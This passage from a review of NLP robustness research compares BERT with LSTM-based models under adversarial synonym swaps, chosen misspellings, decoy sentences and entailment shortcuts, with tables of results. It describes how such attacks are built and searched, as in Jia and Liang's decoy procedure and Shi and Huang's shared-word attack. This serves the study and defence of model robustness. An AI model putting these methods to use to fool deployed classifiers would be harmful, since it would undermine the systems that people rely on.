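| AG News | 18.6% | 22.0% | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Fake news | 10.1% | 11.7% | 0.80 | 0.76 |

BERT's measured errors may therefore include more cases in which the right answer had changed, and its true lead may be larger than the measured one. Of the MR sentences each model had classified correctly, TextFooler fooled the LSTM on 96.2% and BERT on 86.6%, a gap of 9.6 points. The 92% label agreement comes from sentences altered to fool the LSTM. If 92% of the successful attacks on each model were valid, meaning that the right answer had not changed, the valid success rates would be 88.5% and 79.7%, a gap of 8.8 points. If only 85% of those on BERT were valid, its rate would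 be 73.6% and the gap about 15 points. The 85% is an invented figure, because Jin and colleagues collected no ratings of MR sentences altered to fool BERT.

The bias can also go the other way. In Hsieh and colleagues' Yelp experiment, invalid examples seemed more common among the attacks on the LSTM, and correcting for them reduced BERT's lead from 28 points to about 7.

Discarding invalid examples afterwards doesn't fully solve the problem, because an attack stops at its first success. If that success is invalid, the attack may have missed a valid one. A fairer test would attack both models with the same strict limits applied during the search, but Morris and colleagues ran TFAdjusted only on BERT.

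No study appears to have compared pretrained and non-pretrained text classifiers under adaptive word substitution using only examples that people had validated. Huang and colleagues had crowd workers check their altered questions, but they tested semantic parsers, not classifiers. *Elephant in the Room* had people rate texts generated to fool an LSTM, but tested BERT only on texts generated to fool other models.

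AdvGLUE is the largest validated collection for classifiers. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) had five people label each automatically altered text that passed an initial filter. They kept a text only if at least four people agreed and the majority chose the original label. Of the texts that people checked, 20% to 30% failed because the label had changed, and another 30% to 40% because the raters disagreed. The paper reports that around 90% of the attacks' output was invalid or ambiguous, which overstates how often the meaning changed because it includes texts removed by the initial filter. That filter removed 60% to 80% of the texts, either because they failed to fool all the models used to build the benchmark or because they changed too many words.

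Wang and colleagues tested only pretrained models on AdvGLUE. Comparing an LSTM with them on this benchmark now would be unfair, because its filter kept only texts that fooled both BERT and RoBERTa.

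## Spelling errors and character edits

Changing a letter or two seldom changes what a sentence means, so attacks that misspell words avoid most of the dispute over word substitutions. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) checked this in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, using 50 film reviews that a classifier mislabeled because of their letter edits. Human readers found that 48 still expressed the original sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered reviews. Nearly all the errors that such attacks cause are therefore real mistakes by the classifier. Misspellings are also the kind of attack against which BERT compares worst with older models.

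### What a typo does to BERT's input

BERT's subword tokenisation splits "backhand" into "back" and "hand". In *CharBERT*, Ma, Cui and colleagues (2020) removed the "k" and got "b", "ach" and "and". The misspelling shares no piece with the original, so BERT has to infer the word from the rest of the sentence. When Ma and colleagues removed one random letter from each noun in a collection of news text, about 78% of the nouns split into completely different pieces.

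A word-level model has a fixed vocabulary that doesn't include "bachand", so it replaces the typo with a single "unknown word" token. This loses the word entirely, but every other spelling outside the vocabulary gets the same token.

Pruthi and colleagues limit an attacker to four edits: swapping two neighbouring letters, dropping a letter, adding one, or replacing one with a neighbour on the keyboard. The first and last letters of a word must stay in place, because people can usually read a word whose inner letters are jumbled. The attacker also can't edit very common words or words shorter than four letters.

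The number of misspellings this permits is easy to estimate. A word of $L$ letters, with no letter repeated side by side, has $L-3$ inner swaps and $L-2$ inner drops. An attacker can add any of 26 letters in any of $L-1$ gaps, but adding a letter just before or just after an identical inner letter gives the same spelling, which leaves $26(L-1) - (L-2) = 25L - 24$ additions. With about four keyboard neighbours per letter, the total is roughly

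$$(L-3) + (L-2) + (25L-24) + 4(L-2) = 31L - 37$$

or about 240 for "beautiful". Joining BERT's pieces back together recovers the spelling, so two different misspellings can never give the same pieces, and BERT receives about 240 different inputs. A word-level model receives one, apart from the few misspellings that happen to be other words on its list.

In a sentence with ten such words, an attacker can try about 2,400 inputs against BERT and about ten against the word-level model. If each input had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an error, which is unrealistic, the attack would succeed about 91% of the time against BERT and 1% of the time against the word-level model. In practice, the chances differ between the models because an unknown-word token removes all trace of the word, while BERT's pieces may preserve some of it. Experiments are needed to determine whether the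 number of possible inputs or the preserved information has the larger effect.

### One chosen edit against four kinds of model

Pruthi and colleagues trained four models to label film-review sentences as positive or negative. Three were bidirectional LSTMs, which read a sentence in both directions. One took whole words as input, one took characters, and one took both. The fourth was a fine-tuned BERT. The attack tried every permitted edit until the label changed. When two edits were allowed, it kept the single edit that had lowered the model's confidence most, then tried every edit to the remaining words. The table gives accuracy, and "any edit" means the attacker could choose among all four types of edit.

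| Model | No attack | Swap | Drop | Keyboard | Add | Any edit | Relative drop, any edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, words | 79.2% | 64.3% | 63.7% | 60.2% | 60.0% | 58.6% | 26% | 40.2% |
| LSTM, words and characters | 80.5% | 63.9% | 62.8% | 58.4% | 57.8% | 56.6% | 30% | 35.6% |
| LSTM, characters | 70.3% | 53.6% | 48.8% | 40.8% | 33.8% | 32.6% | 54% | 14.0% |
| BERT | 90.3% | 64.1% | 59.2% | 54.3% | 46.2% | 45.8% | 49% | 24.6% |

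One well-chosen edit halved BERT's accuracy. BERT started 11 points above the word-only LSTM and ended 13 points below it, so both the weaker and the stronger form of the claim fail here. Pruthi and colleagues' robustness ranking follows the relative drop in accuracy, with the word-only model first, the model with words and characters second, and the character-only LSTM and BERT roughly level at the bottom. Under attack, however, BERT was still 13 points more accurate than the character-only LSTM.

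The results for single edit types fit the counting argument well. BERT was as accurate as the word-only LSTM under swaps, which give the attacker the fewest options. It was 4.5 points less accurate under drops, 5.9 under keyboard errors and 13.8 under additions, which give by far the most options. Pretraining probably did not make BERT vulnerable, because the character-only LSTM had no pretrained encoder and lost about as large a share of its accuracy.

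### Correcting the spelling first

Pruthi and colleagues built a defence that gives stronger evidence on the same point. It places a word recogniser in front of the classifier. The recogniser is a small LSTM that reads a possibly misspelled sentence and predicts the intended words. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and a count of each letter in between. Swapping two inner letters doesn't change this representation, so the recogniser gives the same output as for the correct spelling.

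The recogniser knows 10,000 words. When it meets one that it can't identify, it can pass the word on as typed, consult a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary, or substitute a neutral word such as "a". To compare these options, Pruthi and colleagues measured a property they call sensitivity. If an attacker can make $n$ altered versions $s'_1, \dots, s'_n$ of a sentence $s$, the recogniser is $W$, and $V$ turns its output into the classifier's input, then

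$$S = E_s\left[\frac{\#_u\big(V(W(s'_1)), \dots, V(W(s'_n))\big)}{n}\right]$$

where $\#_u$ counts the distinct results. Sensitivity is thus the share of the attacker's options that still look different to the classifier.

| Treatment of unidentified words | Words recognised wrongly | Sensitivity, subword or character classifier | BERT, no attack | BERT, one edit | BERT, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
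| Pass on as typed | 10.2% | 30.3% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Second recogniser | 6.9% | 14.7% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Neutral word | 10.6% | 11.3% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Using the neutral word made the recogniser less accurate than using the second recogniser did, but it protected BERT slightly better because it left the attacker with fewer distinct inputs. Training BERT on misspelled sentences that had fooled it raised its accuracy only from 45.8% to 47.0% when the attacker made one character edit.

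When the same recogniser used neutral words, both models received equally few distinct inputs and BERT regained its lead. It had higher accuracy under attack and a smaller relative drop. Under one edit, BERT kept 85% of its accuracy, compared with 79% for the word-only LSTM, whose accuracy fell from 80.1% to 63.2%. BERT's weakness against misspellings therefore seems to come from its tokenisation, and its pretrained layers may even help once that problem is removed.

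The defence can lower accuracy on clean text. Ma and colleagues found that a word recogniser reduced BERT's accuracy from 90.7% to 84.0% on QNLI, a task of deciding whether a passage contains the answer to a question. Pruthi and colleagues saw a smaller loss on a paraphrase-detection task and traced it to the recogniser changing correctly spelled names. *Robust Encodings* (2020) tested a stronger attacker who can make one edit to every word. Under this attack, BERT with a typo corrector averaged only about 35% accuracy across six language tasks. The paper proposes instead giving each group of similar words and their typos a shared code, which BERT reads in place of the text. This guaranteed an average accuracy of 71.3% whichever of these edits the attacker chose.

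### Typing errors in the words that matter

Pruthi and colleagues' attack tries every option, so it is a worst case. Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020), in *Adv-BERT*, studied typos that people might plausibly make at a keyboard, and how much their effect depends on which words contain them. They used gradients to find the words with the most and least influence on BERT's error, then put typos in those words or in random ones.

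| Typos per sentence | Most influential words | Random words | Least influential words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| 1 | 69.0% | 86.1% | 91.7% |
| 5 | 53.6% | 60.8% | 87.2% |
| 10 | 53.0% | 39.3% | 83.9% |

A single typo in the most influential word lowered BERT's score by about 24 points, compared with 1.2 points for a typo in the least influential word. After about seven typos, the gradient method did less damage than random placement because it repeatedly selected words it had already misspelled.

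People notice different typos from the ones that mislead BERT. Ten people looked at 100 sentences for three seconds each. When each sentence had five typos in the words that least influenced BERT's answer, they spotted an error in about 41 sentences. When the typos were in the most influential words, they spotted an error in 19. Readers immediately see the typo in "Ut's a charming and often affecting journey", but it didn't change BERT's answer. Changing "inspire" to "inspird", which BERT splits into "ins", "pi" and "rd", did change the answer.

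Sun and colleagues found that inserting a letter was the least harmful type of error, but in the experiments of Pruthi and colleagues it was the most harmful. The two results are compatible. A typical insertion, such as "applee" for "apple", may leave most of the word's subword pieces intact, so its average effect is small. But an attacker who can insert any letter anywhere has so many options that one is likely to do damage.

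Sun and colleagues also tested the typos chosen against BERT on two recurrent networks with GloVe vectors. With five typos, BERT scored 53.6%, while the GloVe model fell from 85.4% to 75.8%. The attack was adapted to BERT and only transferred to the GloVe model, so the comparison would favour the GloVe model even if the two were equally robust. They conclude that character information makes the GloVe model more robust, but the evidence is weak, because adding it raised accuracy by only 0.3 points on clean text and 0.8 points with one typo.

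How much spelling errors hurt a model also depends heavily on the task. On SQuAD, where a model finds the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage, one typo in a random word of the question lowered BERT's share of exactly correct answers from 80.4% to 35.6%. *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (2021) modelled its errors on real writing mistakes and likewise found that sensitivity to them varies greatly between tasks.

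### Random errors give a different ranking

BERT compares better with other models when the errors are not deliberately chosen. In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020) fine-tuned the larger versions of three pretrained Transformers, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, and compared them with LSTM-based models built for each task. They tested the models on spelling errors, distracting phrases and added sentences.

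Aspillaga and colleagues tested entailment on MultiNLI, making one random typo in the second sentence of each pair, as in "He ran like an athleet". BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 79.5% and a plain bidirectional LSTM's from 70.2% to 65.0%. The relative drops are nearly identical, at 7.6% and 7.4%, so BERT's only advantage was its higher accuracy on clean text. RoBERTa lost 5.2% and XLNet 6.4%. They attribute the Transformers' small losses to self-attention, which can recover information from the rest of the sentence. This explanation is doubtful, because the plain LSTM has no self-attention and its relative loss was no larger than BERT's. A second LSTM-based model, with several stacked layers, fell from 74.2% to 51.1%, so a comparison with that model alone would have made BERT look far more robust.

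The SQuAD test was much harsher because it altered every word of the passage, though not the question. Match-LSTM, the older model, compares the question with the passage word by word. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers.

| Change to each word | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet | Match-LSTM | Relative drop, BERT | Relative drop, Match-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 85.8% | 85.2% | 60.8% | | |
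| Typos collected from real writers | 47.7% | 54.9% | 57.4% | 19.7% | 42.2% | 67.6% |
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | 33.8% | 46.1% | 43.0% | 17.8% | 59.0% | 70.7% |
| Inner letters shuffled | 28.6% | 32.2% | 31.9% | 20.2% | 65.3% | 66.8% |
| One letter replaced by a keyboard neighbour | 23.1% | 30.4% | 27.2% | 9.4% | 72.0% | 84.5% |
| All letters shuffled | 5.5% | 3.3% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 93.3% | 93.3% |

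BERT was more accurate than Match-LSTM in every row, and it lost a smaller share of its accuracy in every row except the last, where the text is close to unreadable. Match-LSTM did about as well with all inner letters shuffled as with only two swapped, which is expected because it reads both kinds of misspelling as unknown words. BERT did better the closer the spelling stayed to the original, presumably because some of the word's pieces survived. So splitting words into pieces can help against errors that no attacker chose, even though it gives an attacker more options. On SNLI, Yang and colleagues similarly found that BERT coped better than an LSTM with random synonym substitutions but worse with the most harmful ones.

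Edits that aren't chosen for their effect on the model can also be too mild to fool it. *Evasion Attacks* applied a fixed series of changes to spam messages, such as replacing letters with digits ("netw0rk cust0mer"), inserting extra spaces and adding a polite closing phrase. None of the messages shown in the paper got past a fine-tuned DistilBERT.

*Models in the Wild* (2019) compared newer text representations with static embeddings under keyboard errors, misspellings and other corruption. It covered question answering, entailment, name finding and sentiment, and found that the newer representations improve robustness but don't guarantee it. *FLUKE* (2025) found that, on average, the models it tested failed more often on natural rewordings than on corrupted spelling. Name finding was an exception, since capital letters and spelling help to identify names.

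### Did BERT learn real typos in pretraining?

BERT scored 14 points higher on real typos than on swapped letters, while Match-LSTM scored only 2 points higher. Aspillaga and colleagues guess that the pretraining text contained real misspellings, and that the pretrained models learned useful vectors for them. Some circumstantial evidence supports this, since at least some of the typos they used came from Wikipedia's revision history and BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia. Its pretraining text may have included some of the same errors before editors corrected them.

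This guess has two alternatives. The experiment could replace a word only if the collection held a real typo for it, so some words stayed intact. That should have helped Match-LSTM too, and its small gain suggests that this was a minor factor. Real typos may also be milder than random swaps and leave more of BERT's word pieces intact. This would help BERT but not a model that treats every misspelling as an unknown word, so this explanation predicts the same pattern as the guess. RoBERTa's results fit the guess poorly. It was pretrained on more text than BERT, yet real typos were only 9 points easier for it than swaps.

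Aspillaga and colleagues similarly suggest that keyboard errors hurt the pretrained models more than swaps do because swaps may be more common in real text. But keyboard errors also hurt Match-LSTM more than swaps do, so pretraining probably isn't needed to explain the difference.

Ma and colleagues' CharBERT adds a character-reading channel to BERT and continues pretraining with artificial typos in 15% of words, which the model has to correct. On a misspelled version of QNLI, BERT's accuracy fell from 90.7% to 63.4% and CharBERT's from 91.7% to 80.1%. Pretraining on typos may well have contributed to the gain in robustness, but the new channel could account for some or all of it. A more direct test of the effect of typos in pretraining would compare two copies of BERT, one pretrained on ordinary text and one on text with the typos corrected.

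### Pretrained encoders that read characters or bytes

If tokenisation is the weak point, typos should hurt a pretrained encoder without subwords less. El Boukkouri, Ferret and colleagues (2020) tested this in *CharacterBERT* by replacing BERT's subword embeddings with ELMo's character-level module, which builds one vector for each whole word, and leaving the Transformer layers unchanged. They pretrained this model and an ordinary BERT on the same text under the same conditions. On entailment between clinical sentences, the two were less than one point apart on clean text. When each word in the test set had a 40% chance of a random misspelling, CharacterBERT was about 5 points ahead. CharacterBERT took 55 hours to pretrain, compared with 26.5 for BERT.

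Other encoders read raw bytes, which for English means single characters. *ByT5* (2021) compares a byte-level model with mT5, its subword counterpart, and reports that mT5's performance dropped more under every kind of noise. Random capitals, as in "rANdOm CaSE", lowered mT5's scores by 25.7 and 14.3 points on two tests and ByT5's by only 1.5 and 0.2. Both models could adapt to the noise during training, and the byte-level advantage may depend on this. *MANTa* (2022) randomly deleted, replaced or inserted 5% to 15% of bytes. Byte-level and subword models did about equally well when they met the noise only at test time. When the training data contained it too, the byte-level models adapted, while the subword model quickly deteriorated.

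*Word-Level Representation From Bytes For Language Modeling* (2022) notes that ByT5's pretraining data, a very large web collection, contains noisy text, which may explain why the model handled dropped letters so well.

Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) removed that complication in *TokSuite* by pretraining fourteen language models that differ only in their tokenisers. Each has about a billion weights besides its embeddings, and all started from the same values and were trained on the same mixture of text. One uses the tokeniser of a multilingual BERT and another uses bytes, as ByT5 does. They tested the models on easy questions that native speakers of five languages had rewritten with realistic errors and variations. The byte-level model was among the most robust, although it was trained on only about 100 gigabytes of text, compared with 471 for the model with the tokeniser of Google's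 Gemma 2. It had less text because every model was trained on the same number of tokens, and bytes are short. The pattern persisted at other model sizes.

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured the mechanism itself. At the same rate of corruption, replacing random characters disturbed the sequence of tokens 4 to 10 times as much as deleting random words. They then tested nine models that turn sentences into vectors, most of them built on BERT or similar encoders, and fitted the decline in each model's score $\rho$ at noise rate $\varepsilon$ to

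$$\frac{\rho(\varepsilon)}{\rho(0)} = A e^{-k\varepsilon} + (1 - A)$$

with $A$ close to 1 for all nine. For deleted words, the decay rate $k$ was between 1.41 and 1.57 in every model. For altered characters it ranged from 5.68 to 8.70. With one character in ten altered, the most robust model would therefore keep about 57% of its score and the least robust 42%, whereas deleting one word in ten would leave every model with about 86%. Part of the gap between the two kinds of noise arises because altering a tenth of the characters damages far more than a tenth of the words. The spread among models is harder to explain that way, and models that shared a tokeniser differed much less.

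All these comparisons used random or hand-written errors. An attacker searching for the most harmful misspelling has as many to try against a byte-level encoder as against BERT, and the character-only LSTM of Pruthi and colleagues lost more than half its accuracy when an attacker chose a single-letter edit. Reading characters can reduce the harm from an average typo but still leave a model vulnerable to typos an attacker selects.

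## Added sentences and misleading word overlap

Added text leaves the original intact, unlike synonyms and misspellings. The right answer stays the same, so a model that changes its answer is oversensitive. Other tests keep most of a text's words but change its meaning, and with it the right answer. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) calls a model's failure to respond to such a change overstability.

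They point out that added text can also expose overstability. An irrelevant sentence may share most of its words with a question, and a model that ignores the few words that differ will treat the sentence as the answer.

### Decoy sentences in question answering

Jia and Liang added decoy sentences to the passages in SQuAD. One question was which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the correct answer, given in the passage, was John Elway. When they added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", a model that had answered correctly changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

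They made these decoys in four steps.

1. Software changes the question by swapping nouns and adjectives for antonyms, and names and numbers for ones with similar GloVe vectors. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, such as "Central Park".
3. It turns the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
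4. Crowd workers correct the grammar and discard any sentence that contradicts the right answer.

AddOneSent adds one of the approved sentences at random. AddSent tries up to five on the model and keeps the most harmful. Two other attacks add ten words that need not form a sentence. AddAny searches for a harmful sequence of common words and words from the question, while AddCommon searches only common words.

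AddOneSent barely affected people, whose F1 score fell from 92.6 to 89.2. The more selective AddSent lowered the average F1 of 16 older models from 75.4 to 36.4. Aspillaga and colleagues later tested the larger BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet against all four attacks. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers.

| Added text | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet | Match-LSTM | Relative drop, BERT | Relative drop, Match-LSTM |
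|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 85.8% | 85.2% | 60.8% | | |
| AddOneSent | 64.6% | 70.3% | 67.7% | 30.0% | 21.7% | 50.7% |
| AddSent | 55.9% | 61.5% | 61.6% | 24.8% | 32.2% | 59.2% |
| AddAny | 71.4% | 77.3% | 78.8% | 35.7% | 13.5% | 41.3% |
| AddCommon | 81.1% | 84.3% | 83.0% | 52.5% | 1.7% | 13.7% |

BERT had higher accuracy than Match-LSTM under every attack and a smaller relative drop, so these results support both forms of the claim. They don't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the two models also differ in architecture and size.

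The AddSent row may understate BERT's lead. BERT scored about 62% on decoys chosen to fool older models and 55.9% on decoys chosen to fool BERT. Match-LSTM probably wasn't tested on decoys chosen to fool the exact copy being tested. Aspillaga and colleagues couldn't obtain the weights that Jia and Liang had attacked, and their own copy scored 24.2% on decoys meant for a different version of Match-LSTM, slightly lower than the 24.8% it scored on decoys meant for its own version.

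The AddAny and AddCommon rows show transferred attacks, so they probably overstate the robustness of every model in the table. Jia and Liang searched for these word sequences using two older models, Match-LSTM and BiDAF, and nobody repeated the search against BERT. A search against the model itself can do far more damage. AddAny lowered the original Match-LSTM's F1 from 71.4 to 7.6, but the copy still answered 38.3% of questions exactly right on the same sequences.

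A model that is more robust on average can still be confidently wrong on a particular question. Asked which company took over Edison Machine Works, all three pretrained models gave the decoy's answer, "Stark Industries", instead of "General Electric". RoBERTa, which had the highest accuracy under AddOneSent, was also the most confident in this wrong answer, at 99.9%, compared with 75.5% for BERT.

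Training on decoys can raise a model's score without making it much more robust to other decoys. When Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on passages with decoys, its F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they moved the decoy from the end of the passage to the beginning and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2, compared with 34.3 for a model without this training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and a few familiar fake answers.

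A pretrained encoder can learn similar shortcuts. *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (2020) trained RoBERTa on only the answer options from multiple-choice tests, without the passages or questions. RoBERTa still scored well above chance, and patterns in the options helped it more when the options included adversarial wrong answers. High scores after training on such options may therefore overstate robustness.

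Irrelevant text still causes errors in much newer models. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that reasoning models became less accurate and wrote longer chains of reasoning as the distracting text became more similar to the question. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that irrelevant documents lowered a language model's scores on factual questions by 30–40%. Training on questions with irrelevant context reduced this drop to 10%.

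### Empty phrases in entailment

Decoys of this kind don't suit entailment, because an added sentence could change how the two texts are related. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, instead added tautologies, statements that are true whatever the circumstances. In MultiNLI, a hypothesis $h$ can follow from a premise $p$, contradict it or do neither (the "neutral" label). Adding a tautology $t$ to either sentence leaves the answer unchanged:

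$$(p \Rightarrow h) \iff (p \wedge t \Rightarrow h) \iff (p \Rightarrow h \wedge t)$$

For example, "He ran like an athlete" becomes "He ran like an athlete and true is true". This is odd English, but annotators' labels for such pairs still matched the originals 91% of the time.

Aspillaga and colleagues ran these tests on MultiNLI with the pretrained models and the two LSTM-based models from their spelling tests, one plain and one with stacked layers.

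| Added text | BERT | Plain LSTM | Stacked LSTM | Relative drop, BERT | Relative drop, plain LSTM | Relative drop, stacked LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 70.2% | 74.2% | | | |
| "and true is true", after the hypothesis | 61.2% | 57.0% | 47.2% | 28.8% | 18.8% | 36.4% |
| "and false is not true", after the hypothesis | 57.3% | 51.4% | 39.5% | 33.4% | 26.8% | 46.8% |
| "and true is true" five times, after the premise | 83.7% | 49.7% | 48.2% | 2.7% | 29.2% | 35.0% |

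When the phrase followed the hypothesis, BERT remained more accurate than the plain LSTM but lost a larger share of its accuracy. Its lead shrank from 15.8 points to 4.2 with "and true is true" and to 5.9 with the negated phrase. BERT was also more accurate than the stacked LSTM but lost a smaller share of its accuracy, so whether BERT loses less depends on which LSTM it is compared with. When the phrases followed the premise, BERT was far more robust than either LSTM.

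In tests by Aspillaga and colleagues, adding a phrase without a negation lowered BERT's score by 24.8 points, and the negated phrase lowered it by only 3.9 more. These figures suggest that negation was not the main cause of the drop, although Aspillaga and colleagues conclude that pretrained Transformers are fragile to strong negation words. Naik and colleagues had found much the same in older models. If negation were the problem, adding "not" should have made these models predict "contradiction" more often. Instead, they predicted "neutral" more often, apparently because the extra words reduced the overlap between hypothesis and premise.

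BERT's errors fit this explanation, since most were entailed pairs that it labelled neutral. RoBERTa's do not, because it mostly labelled neutral pairs as entailed. XLNet's results are also hard to explain by overlap. Adding one tautology after the hypothesis lowered its accuracy by about 20%, but repeating the tautology brought accuracy back almost to its original level, even though each repetition reduced the overlap further.

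As with decoys, retraining can teach a model to handle one particular phrase and little else. After Naik and colleagues trained the plain LSTM on examples containing "and false is not true", its accuracy on the test with that phrase rose from 51.4% to 68.9%. When the test used "green is not red" instead, the retrained model's accuracy was 49.0%.

### Antonyms and shared words

To test whether models notice a change in meaning, Naik and colleagues replaced one word in a sentence with its antonym and paired the result with the original. For example, they paired "The Joint Venture had justified itself by failure" with the same sentence ending in "success". The intended label is always "contradiction", but annotators agreed with it for only 86% of a sample, partly because the software sometimes picked an antonym for the wrong sense of the word.

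BERT labelled 64.6% of these pairs correctly, compared with 13.2% for the plain LSTM and 15.1% for the stacked LSTM. Random guessing would give 33%. The LSTMs did worse than chance because the two sentences in each pair are almost identical, and they treated high word overlap as a sign of entailment. In Naik and colleagues' experiments, false predictions of entailment made up about 86% of the errors.

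This is one of the largest advantages for a pretrained model on any of these tests, but some of it could come from a bias toward predicting "contradiction". All the pairs have that label, so a model that predicted it for every input would score 100%. A fairer test would include pairs with a synonym in place of the antonym. Aspillaga and colleagues suggest that the size and variety of the pretraining text explain the advantage. If so, RoBERTa should have beaten BERT, since it was pretrained on about ten times as much text, but it scored lower, at 63.9%. XLNet did best, with 74.7%.

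A related test changes quantities, for example replacing "1/6" with "less than 1/6" in "Adam spent 1/6 of his lifetime in adolescence". BERT scored 56.8%, and the plain LSTM scored 31.3%, slightly below chance.

Shi and Huang (2019), in *Robustness to Modification with Shared Words in Paraphrase Identification*, used an adaptive attack on models that decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. The attack changes both questions at once, so the meaning of each may change while the relation between them stays the same.

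When two questions match, the attack replaces words they share. It changed "What is ultimate purpose of life?" and "What is the purpose of life, if not money?" into questions about the "measure of value". The new questions still match, but BERT went from 99.4% confident that the pair matched to 85.2% confident that it didn't. When two questions don't match, the attack puts the same words into both. For example, it put "credit" and "score" into a question about recovering a Gmail account and another about school management software. BERT then labelled them a match, although one was still about how to get something back and the other was about what was best.

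To find a word $w$ that fits both questions, the attack masks one position in each and multiplies the probabilities that a pretrained BERT gives $w$ in the two contexts $c_1$ and $c_2$:

$$P(w \mid c_1, c_2) = P(w \mid c_1)\, P(w \mid c_2)$$

The attack tries the most probable words on the target model and keeps the ones that most reduce that model's confidence in the right label. Shi and Huang ran it against BERT and two older models, BiMPM, which uses LSTMs, and DIIN, which uses a convolutional network. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 Quora pairs and on 1,000 pairs of news sentences from the MRPC collection. The last column shows accuracy under attack after adversarial training, in which altered pairs made up about a tenth of each training batch.

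| Data and model | Original pairs | Altered pairs | Altered pairs, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora, BiMPM | 93.7% | 11.1% | 21.4% |
| Quora, DIIN | 94.6% | 19.6% | 53.6% |
| Quora, BERT | 94.3% | 24.1% | 66.0% |
| MRPC, BiMPM | 92.3% | 1.7% | 36.9% |
| MRPC, DIIN | 95.2% | 24.3% | 63.7% |
| MRPC, BERT | 97.0% | 23.8% | 87.0% |

BERT beat DIIN by only 4.5 points on Quora under attack and did not beat it on MRPC. But BERT gained the most from adversarial training, rising by 42 points on Quora and 63 on MRPC. The same method produced the altered pairs for training and testing, so these gains may not carry over to other attacks.

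Some altered pairs had the wrong label. Crowd workers gave the expected label to 92% of original Quora pairs and 79% of altered pairs that BERT misclassified. If the workers made mistakes equally often on both, the right answer had changed in about 15% of these altered pairs, and most of BERT's errors would still be real.

### Cue words and the HANS test

All these failures could arise if models learn shortcuts, patterns that usually predict the right label in the training data but have little to do with the task. Niven and Kao (2019) found an example in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*. In their task, a model is given a claim and a reason, and has to pick which of two assumptions links the reason to the claim. For example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is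 that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

In its best run, the larger BERT scored 77%, three points below untrained people. Niven and Kao suspected that it relied on cue words such as "not". For a cue $k$ in a dataset of $n$ examples, let $\alpha_k$ be the number of examples where $k$ occurs in only one of the two assumptions, and $c_k$ the number of those where that assumption is the right one. They define

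$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\alpha_k}{n} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{productivity} = \frac{c_k}{\alpha_k}$$

The word "not" appeared in only one of the two assumptions in 64% of examples (its coverage), and that assumption was the correct one in 61% of those cases (its productivity). Someone who picked the assumption with "not" in those cases and guessed in the rest would be right about 57% of the time without reading the argument. On the test set alone, productivity was only 52%, so BERT must have used other cues as well.

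Niven and Kao then trained models on the assumptions alone, without the claim or the reason, which makes the task meaningless. BERT still reached 71% in its best run, compared with 58% for an LSTM with GloVe vectors. Finally, they balanced the cues by adding a copy of each example with the claim negated and the right answer reversed. BERT's best score fell to 53% and its average to 50%, which is chance. Pretraining had made BERT better at finding subtle cues, and its lead on the original test came from this skill rather than from understanding the arguments.

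Aspillaga and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion on MultiNLI. When they removed the premise, BERT scored 35.5%, the same as always choosing the most common label, while the stacked LSTM scored 45.2%. They infer that pretrained models don't exploit cues in the hypothesis. But their models had learned from complete pairs, so BERT may have scored low because it handles a missing premise badly. Niven and Kao's method of training on the incomplete input better tests whether usable cues exist, and their balanced test set shows more directly whether a model depends on them.

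Models can also use word overlap as a shortcut. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test set that covers three versions of this shortcut. A model may assume that a premise entails any sentence made from its words (lexical overlap), any unbroken run of its words (subsequence), or any of its complete grammatical parts (constituent). The assumption gives the right answer in half of the examples. The table gives accuracy on the other half, where it fails, for ESIM, BERT and SPINN, an older model that takes each sentence's grammatical structure as input. All three were trained on MultiNLI.

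| Shortcut | Premise | Wrong conclusion | ESIM | SPINN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 1% | 2% | 16% |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 2% | 6% | 4% |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 1% | 11% | 16% |

BERT did better than ESIM on all three, but far worse than the 50% expected by chance. Crowd workers scored 77% on the same kinds of example. The training data seems to be the main cause. MultiNLI contains 2,158 examples that support the lexical-overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-style examples to the training data, BERT and ESIM both scored almost 100%. A model without pretraining could therefore learn to avoid the shortcut from enough counterexamples, at least when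 they followed the same templates as the test.

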